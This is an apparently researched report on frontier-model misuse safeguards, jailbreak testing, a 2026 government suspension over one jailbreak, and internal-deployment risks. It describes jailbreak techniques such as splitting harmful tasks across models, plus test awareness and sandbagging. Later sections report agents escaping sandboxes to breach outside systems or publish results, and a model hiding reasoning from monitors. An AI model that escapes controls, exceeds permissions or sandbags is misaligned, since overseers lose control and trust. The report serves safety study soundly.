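| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks on Fable 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | Got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
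| UK AI Security Institute | About two more days | Sometimes got through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably complete long ones |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |

In these results, b rises with effort, and it rises sooner for single questions than for long tasks, which give the classifiers more chances to trigger. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its findings were interim and came from a compressed testing period. Its testing was still under way when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute also had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so its times can't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

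Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK institute developed its own method and got answers to single requests within hours. A test with a fixed list of known attacks measures b only for people who copy attacks.

The automated attacker was an agent built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It could divide a task into smaller pieces and try again after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks when attacking Opus 4.7 and 57% when attacking Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, compared with 5% when attacking Fable 5 with the new safeguards. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

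But these tests measure only part of what the formula requires. Anthropic chose tasks that models such as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Someone who wanted help with one of these tasks would do better to use Opus 4.8 directly. Anything Fable 5 could add to the public's abilities would come from harder tasks that only the full model can do. The tests don't measure b for those harder tasks, though it might be lower because they take longer and give the classifiers more to detect.

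For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed some of the tasks, improved the grading and ran the test eight times on each model, so the new results can't be compared directly with the original 5%. Fable 5.1 resisted the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

### Turning effort into risk

Anthropic expects Fable 5's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. To judge whether that is long enough, a developer needs to know how long attackers are willing to keep trying. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to combine these two lengths of time.

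Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how much time they spend. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent, which is close to b(e). When testers do something that would get a real user banned, they keep their accounts, but the developer adds the time that replacing an account would take.

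The developer then estimates the expected harm per year:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts at serious harm each year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the model available minus R without it.

Safeguards lower R by making each step take longer:

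p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_full(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests, Q is how many an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past them. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would make five requests a day without safeguards, which would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. If half of all would-be attackers would continue for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 100 answers by four-fifths.

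Clymer and colleagues apply this to novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Safeguards that experts break in several days might last much longer against these novices. The published tests of Fable 5 don't establish this, because they lasted from hours to days and give too few points to show the shape of the curve over weeks.

The method also relies on simplifying assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false. For example, it assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not the AI model has safeguards. They argue that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates, but they also describe their own model of the risk as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

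The curve can change suddenly after release. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort, and b rises for everyone. In one simulation, with illustrative parameters, the risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be in time. This reasoning suits a weapons project that takes months. Clymer and colleagues do not settle how to handle harms that can happen much faster, possibly including some cyberattacks.

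The developer's own changes also make old measurements obsolete. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that a classifier added in July blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. That figure describes b for a single attack, and a new technique could have a very different success rate. Tests of the June version no longer described the service after Anthropic replaced the biology classifier in August. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers keep attacking their own safeguards for as long as the model is available.

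### Testing a stand-in

The public competition and most of the outside testing for Fable 5 used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in. Both models used the same second-stage classifier, but a probe has to be fitted to a particular model, so Anthropic trained a separate probe for Opus 4.8 on the same data. Anthropic considers the two sets of safeguards similar but not identical.

The difference could affect the results in either direction, because Fable 5's probe might be better or worse than the substitute. Fable 5 might also understand a heavily disguised request that the stand-in, Opus 4.8, can't follow, so an attack could fail on Opus 4.8 but work on Fable 5. Clymer and colleagues accept substitute safeguards in a test only if they are a conservative proxy, meaning that the real ones are at least as hard to get past, so being similar to the real ones is not enough.

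Outside testers worked on the released version of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone or finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and for none of 100 clearly harmful ones. If the harmful questions were independent, zero successes in 100 would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

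### Early and helpful-only versions

The estimate of U_full has similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of early versions of Mythos 5. In biology, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for expert testing, trials with human participants and automated tests on known weapons. It expected that version and the finished model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare their performance directly. If later training made the finished model more capable, the tests understated U_full.

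Anthropic ran its automated tests about new biological weapons on the finished Mythos 5 because the model was unlikely to refuse those tasks. This avoids a mismatch between the tested model and the finished one, but it works only for tasks that look harmless enough for an ordinary model to accept.

Trials with people are also small. In one trial on new chemical weapons, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. With three people in the comparison group, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. Uncertainty about U_full matters less when b is close to zero, but it makes the harm from a jailbreak hard to estimate.

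### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Anthropic tried three ways of measuring this recognition in Mythos 5. It translated the model's internal activity into text, searched that activity for patterns linked to testing, and asked the model afterwards how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. All three measures helped to distinguish tests from real use but agreed only weakly with one another. Tests based on real programming sessions were the hardest for the model to recognise.

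Anthropic then tried suppressing each of three patterns linked to test awareness in 200 scenarios. When it suppressed one of them, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more, including by cooperating more with harmful requests. The model still rarely helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the interference itself may explain part of the increase.

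If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, safety tests will make its refusals look more reliable than they are, and the estimate of b will be too low. The classifiers offer some protection against this error, because they do not depend on the model's willingness to refuse. Anthropic thinks test awareness is unlikely to have seriously undermined its assessment of Mythos 5's behaviour, but its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of the analysis the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

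A model could also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might hide a dangerous ability to avoid stricter safeguards, and the developer would then underestimate U_full. To look for this, Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review 2,440 records of tests in biology, hacking and AI research. A researcher then checked the nine that Mythos Preview had scored as most suspicious:

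- In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but decided to do the task properly.
- In two, it stated that it would not try as hard as it could on the most harmful part of a biology task.
- In one, the model decided not to use a trick that would have inflated its score.

Anthropic found no concerning case in the finished Mythos 5. It concluded that the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on the results, because the model generally still did the work and was open about its limitations. But that hesitation shows that removing refusal training doesn't always remove a model's reluctance. The review would also miss a model that held back without any sign of it in the text.

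In 2025, Clymer and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, partly because language models did not seem able to deceive testers reliably. A developer that relies on this assumption has to check it again for each new model.

### Tasks split among permitted requests

The formula assumes that a harmful task either gets through or goes to the fallback, but an attacker can divide the task into parts, some of which look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less often. The combination produced insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative posts much more often than either model alone, without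 the capable model having to give a harmful answer.

In tests of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures of the safeguards. Anthropic judged that one was permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without telling Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Four of these ten produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

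Under the formula, b could be zero in such cases, since the classifiers correctly allowed each request. The released version would still provide uplift if the weaker model could not have succeeded without it. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without help. A controlled test could check this by giving the same testers the same amount of time with only the weaker model. Anthropic's expectation is plausible here because the flaws were already publicly documented, but it may not hold for unpublished flaws.

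The competitions for Fable 5 could not have measured the uplift from a model that does only part of the work. Participants could use other models, but an attack counted only if the tested model did all the important intellectual work. That rule makes sense for finding failures in a classifier, but to estimate what the public can do with the released version, a developer also has to count successes in which the model only helped.

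### What independent access would add

Outsiders who use only the public service have trouble testing either the full model or its safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would store them. A score from the public service reflects both models' abilities and the classifiers' behaviour, so it can't show how capable the full model is.

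Testers with deeper access could measure each part of the formula. With the full model, they could estimate U_full and judge whether an answer from a jailbreak was as useful as an unrestricted one. If they could see which safeguard stopped an attack, they could find weaknesses faster than by trial and error. They could also choose harder tasks than the developer did, keep testing for weeks, and publish their failures as well as their successes.

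Independent testing has already led to changes in safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found ways past early versions of the company's classifiers. One was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to rethink the design instead of only blocking that attack.

An outside body can also compare different developers' safeguards by testing their models in similar ways, which a developer that tests only its own models can't do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the models with the strongest safeguards require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request.

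Access before release matters because the developer can still change the safeguards or postpone the launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. Under earlier arrangements, government researchers had received versions from several stages of development, non-public configurations, and data about the classifiers. The contracted testers of Fable 5.1 partly made up for the institute's lack of access, but Anthropic chose and paid them.

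After Fable 5's release, security researchers can also report possible jailbreaks through Anthropic's programme on HackerOne. Their reports can reveal attacks that earlier testers missed. But reports of successful attacks do not show how many people tried and failed, or how long they spent, so nobody can calculate b(e) from them alone.

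## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government blocked access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a report of one jailbreak. The model returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. The government and the developer disagreed about the risk of the released version, and even about what to compare it with.

### From release to suspension

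Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. It had told the government about the planned date several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

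Amazon's role surprised many people because the company is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share the details. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials had been in contact.

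Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

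The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. This suggests officials were worried about the underlying model as well as the safeguards on Fable 5. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its defences. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so if the bar applies to what a model can do without safeguards, no classifier could bring Fable 5 below it.

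### What the jailbreak produced

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed showed only a few minor flaws that were already known. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, so Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the order.

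Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, so taking Fable 5 offline could not keep these results from an attacker. Opus 4.8 was the fallback for flagged requests, so the full model added nothing on these tasks beyond what the fallback could do.

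Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. In her view, defenders need this kind of help from AI models to keep up with attackers.

The exploit demonstration is harder to describe as routine defence, because Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list exploit development among the high-risk uses it intends to block. The demonstration may have been trivial, since much weaker models could write it, but the safeguards still allowed something close to a prohibited use.

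A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of being "overly confident". The source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when officials raised it.

### The choice of baseline

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak. How much uplift the Amazon finding shows depends on which baseline is used.

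| Baseline | Uplift from the Amazon finding |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 with its safeguards working | Some, because the model did work that the safeguards should have stopped |
| Search engines and ordinary security tools, without AI | Possibly some, especially for a novice |
| Other AI models available in June 2026 | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |

Anthropic used other available models as its baseline. The argument for this is that withdrawing a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour but little else, and that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if one such jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

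The government did not explain its reasoning in the order, but it acted on evidence that a safeguard had failed. There is also a case for this approach, because only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and a technique that produces something harmless might produce something dangerous when a more skilled person uses it. If officials wait until someone demonstrates a uniquely dangerous result, attackers may already have the technique.

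The two positions come apart on whether the technique would also work for flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic concluded that it had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparison it described covered only the flaws in the report. Suppose that the technique worked on every flaw Fable 5 could find, and that a third of those flaws were beyond all weaker models. The chance that five randomly chosen flaws would all be within the weaker models' reach is:

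(2/3)^5 ≈ 0.13

With ten flaws, it would be less than 2%. But researchers tend to try known or easy flaws first instead of choosing at random, which makes a harmless-looking sample more likely. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. It would also record how often each model succeeds, because a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts is less useful than one that finds it every time.

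Developers had not agreed on which baseline to use before the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) described the choice as an open question. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021, so a model's uplift does not shrink when competitors catch up. Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 used a moving baseline. This gives a better estimate of the risk a single release adds at the time, but it allows total risk to rise through a series of small steps, as with open-weight models.

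### The terms of the return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, so some trusted users regained the full model before the public regained the safeguarded version. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block the reported technique, though it still considered the technique harmless. The settlement did not require either side to accept the other's baseline, but it caused extra false alarms for ordinary programmers.

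The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the developer's summary of CAISI's opinion, but the praise for the original safeguards is notable because the Commerce Department had imposed the controls. Safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against one technique, so CAISI's opinion doesn't show that the Amazon researchers were wrong. It also doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable.

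Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic objected that the order did not come from a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, though it does not oppose the government having the power to block unsafe releases.

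Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. Early access to both the model and its safeguards would let officials estimate the risk of the released version before launch, when a disagreement would disrupt users less.

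### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common standard for grading jailbreaks. It began writing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
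|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
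| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could help even an expert hacker and still be very hard to reproduce.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

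Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Many Java programs use Log4j to record their activity, and an attacker could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain, but it would score zero on breadth if the technique worked only on this flaw, and zero on discoverability if the finder kept the technique secret. The total might then be modest, even though Log4Shell was one of the most serious software flaws ever found. The assessors could correct for this by raising the level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one of the reasons for doing so.

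Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak to get the same answer today. Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain over what is already available is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easy it is to use.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. If it also worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, its capability gain would be above zero, and its breadth and ease of use would count too. The scale makes the June disagreement more precise but does not resolve it. Both sides could accept all four axes and still give the jailbreak very different levels if they disagreed about capability gain, because a zero on that axis makes it CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

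### Who should do the scoring

The rule against lowering a level limits how far a developer can play down a jailbreak, but it gives little protection if the same developer decides that the capability gain is zero.

Researchers who report jailbreaks have other complaints about developers. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, developers often have no clear way to get a report to the right team, so researchers need personal contacts. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is open but unpaid, while its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive. The article attributes this difference to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5, since the cyber risks do not appear to be more severe.

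The think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and rate their severity. This would address the main gaps in the evidence about Fable 5. Testing variants would help show whether a technique works on harder tasks, and testing other developers' models would establish the baseline without relying on the company whose product is at stake.

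Even an independent rating would not determine how to respond to a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with two decades of experience in scoring software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity, but security teams later added other systems to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it and to decide how urgently to act. Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, but the draft does not specify a level at which a government should order a model offline.

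### The scale and the baseline since July

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that on 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft scale. The proposal does not bind the government. In August, the White House announced its own framework for evaluating frontier models but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check which baseline officials now use.

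Weak safeguards on some other models have complicated the comparison with Fable 5. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. If assessors include in the baseline what attackers can get from a cheaply jailbroken competitor, one company's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of another company's model look less serious.

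The baseline rose again in September with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. In the paper's simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. A Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocked only this level of ability would have given an attacker a large capability gain in June and little or none by October, though the attacker could do just as much damage with it.

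## Using the full model inside the company

Whatever version the public gets, the developer keeps the full model on its own computers, and its employees usually work with it before anyone else does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, meaning that only the organisation that developed a system can use it. They expected companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems internal, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use.

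### Risks that a weaker public version leaves in place

A thief who breaks into the company can take the full model, whichever version customers use. Anthropic has conceded that a determined state might get Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities this way. Even if the public servers hold only a weight-reduced model, the company has to run the full model somewhere for its employees. Encryption protects stored copies, but the company must decrypt the weights to run the model.

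The full model can also cause harm even if no one steals it or uses it maliciously. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards and more access than customer-facing systems. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The same model can therefore be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

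Employees also use the full model to build its successors. Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. A company that automates their work can turn a small lead into a large one. Filtering the public model or adding a classifier to the public service does not slow this down.

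The gap between insiders and the public can widen. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can also run a model on a scale few customers could afford. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Outsiders learn about a model on sale from users, journalists and rival companies, but they learn only what the developer chooses to tell them about an internal one.

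### What the frameworks and laws require

OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development applies to internal use. When OpenAI applied the rule to Astra, it noted that the model could take harmful actions on its own during internal work as well as after release. An employee with the right permissions could also deliberately misuse an internal system.

Anthropic's policy deals with internal risk mainly through its Risk Reports, without an automatic halt when a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains one reason Anthropic replaced its older, stricter policy. If crossing a threshold can force a company to pause, the company has an incentive not to declare that its model has done so. OpenAI's rule creates the same incentive, although OpenAI did declare Astra Critical.

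Kwon and Casper compared how the European and American rules treated internal use as of January 2026.

| Rule | Coverage of internal use | Main information for regulators | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covers systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those built and used only for scientific research | The company's general safety framework; a detailed Model Report only when the model goes on the market | Serious incidents at any stage |
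| California's SB 53 | Explicit | Quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Explicit, but limited to New York | The same summaries, and a register of developers | Within 72 hours |

Some duties in the state laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but the laws do not define the word. In Europe, coverage depends largely on what counts as scientific research, and a company might describe a model that designs experiments as a research tool even if it also writes production code. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would not cover purely internal systems, because regulators could enforce it only after an external release. However, Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that in most of them, a regulator could read the word "deploy" to include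 internal use.

Kwon and Casper also question whether periodic reports suit systems that change continuously. A company can retrain an internal model, or connect it to new tools, without issuing the fixed versions that customers expect. Neither state law specifies which changes require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries. The third quarter of 2026 included a breach by OpenAI's agents, a two-week training pause, Astra's Critical rating and release, and the start of another pause. A quarter-end summary would have come too late to influence most of these decisions. Regulators also receive only summaries, not the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check those summaries.

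### Tests that reached real systems

Incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do harm outside the company before its release. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment during an internal hacking test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

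OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full hacking ability. After later tests, the company concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Anyone who tests a full model without its service-level restrictions loses the same protection and needs another way to contain the model.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents also involved models running without their usual cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside organisation's test environment was misconfigured. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta described similar behaviour and that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests.

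A model can get around a restriction even when its task doesn't involve hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Staff asked it to improve a method for training small language models in a public contest, and told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to publish them. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in it and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

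These cases show that models can exceed their permissions while pursuing a task, but not that any model had a lasting aim of its own, which is Apollo Research's main worry. Even without such an aim, a model that is good at hacking and ignores limits can damage other people's systems.

### OpenAI's controls and pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls on its own work with Astra after concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The controls included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. The company extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. By the public release, OpenAI also required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them.

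These controls are expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covered. That figure excludes the time lost when OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer to use internally than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It recreated the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face breach and gave the models opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its public safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

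But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. Astra's better behaviour in tests may mean that it is more obedient, in which case the company needs its monitors less often. But Astra may only have become better at appearing obedient, and the monitors would then be less likely to reveal it.

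On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access during a training exercise and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

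That month, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such a decision does not settle whether or how employees may keep using the model.

In November, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which separates a model's life into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞 describes the main arrangements:

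- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training runs have no internet connection.
- In staff use, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal chat, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. It requires tests of the model's behaviour first, and uses the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as in the public service.
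- For public release, it adds more safety tests, and outside organisations also test its most capable models.

Employees doing ordinary work don't necessarily have access to an unrestricted model. The least restricted versions are in research, where staff need to test them. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have ended the September incident sooner, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the order.

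### Anthropic's pauses and its 14-day wait

In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job.

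In November, Anthropic went further, although no new incident had prompted it. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It also halted the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. The halt protects the public from misuse of those models, but it widens the gap between what Anthropic's employees can use and what everyone else can.

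Anthropic is also trying out a limit on its own use of new models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company can use this time to look for problems before the model influences its successors.

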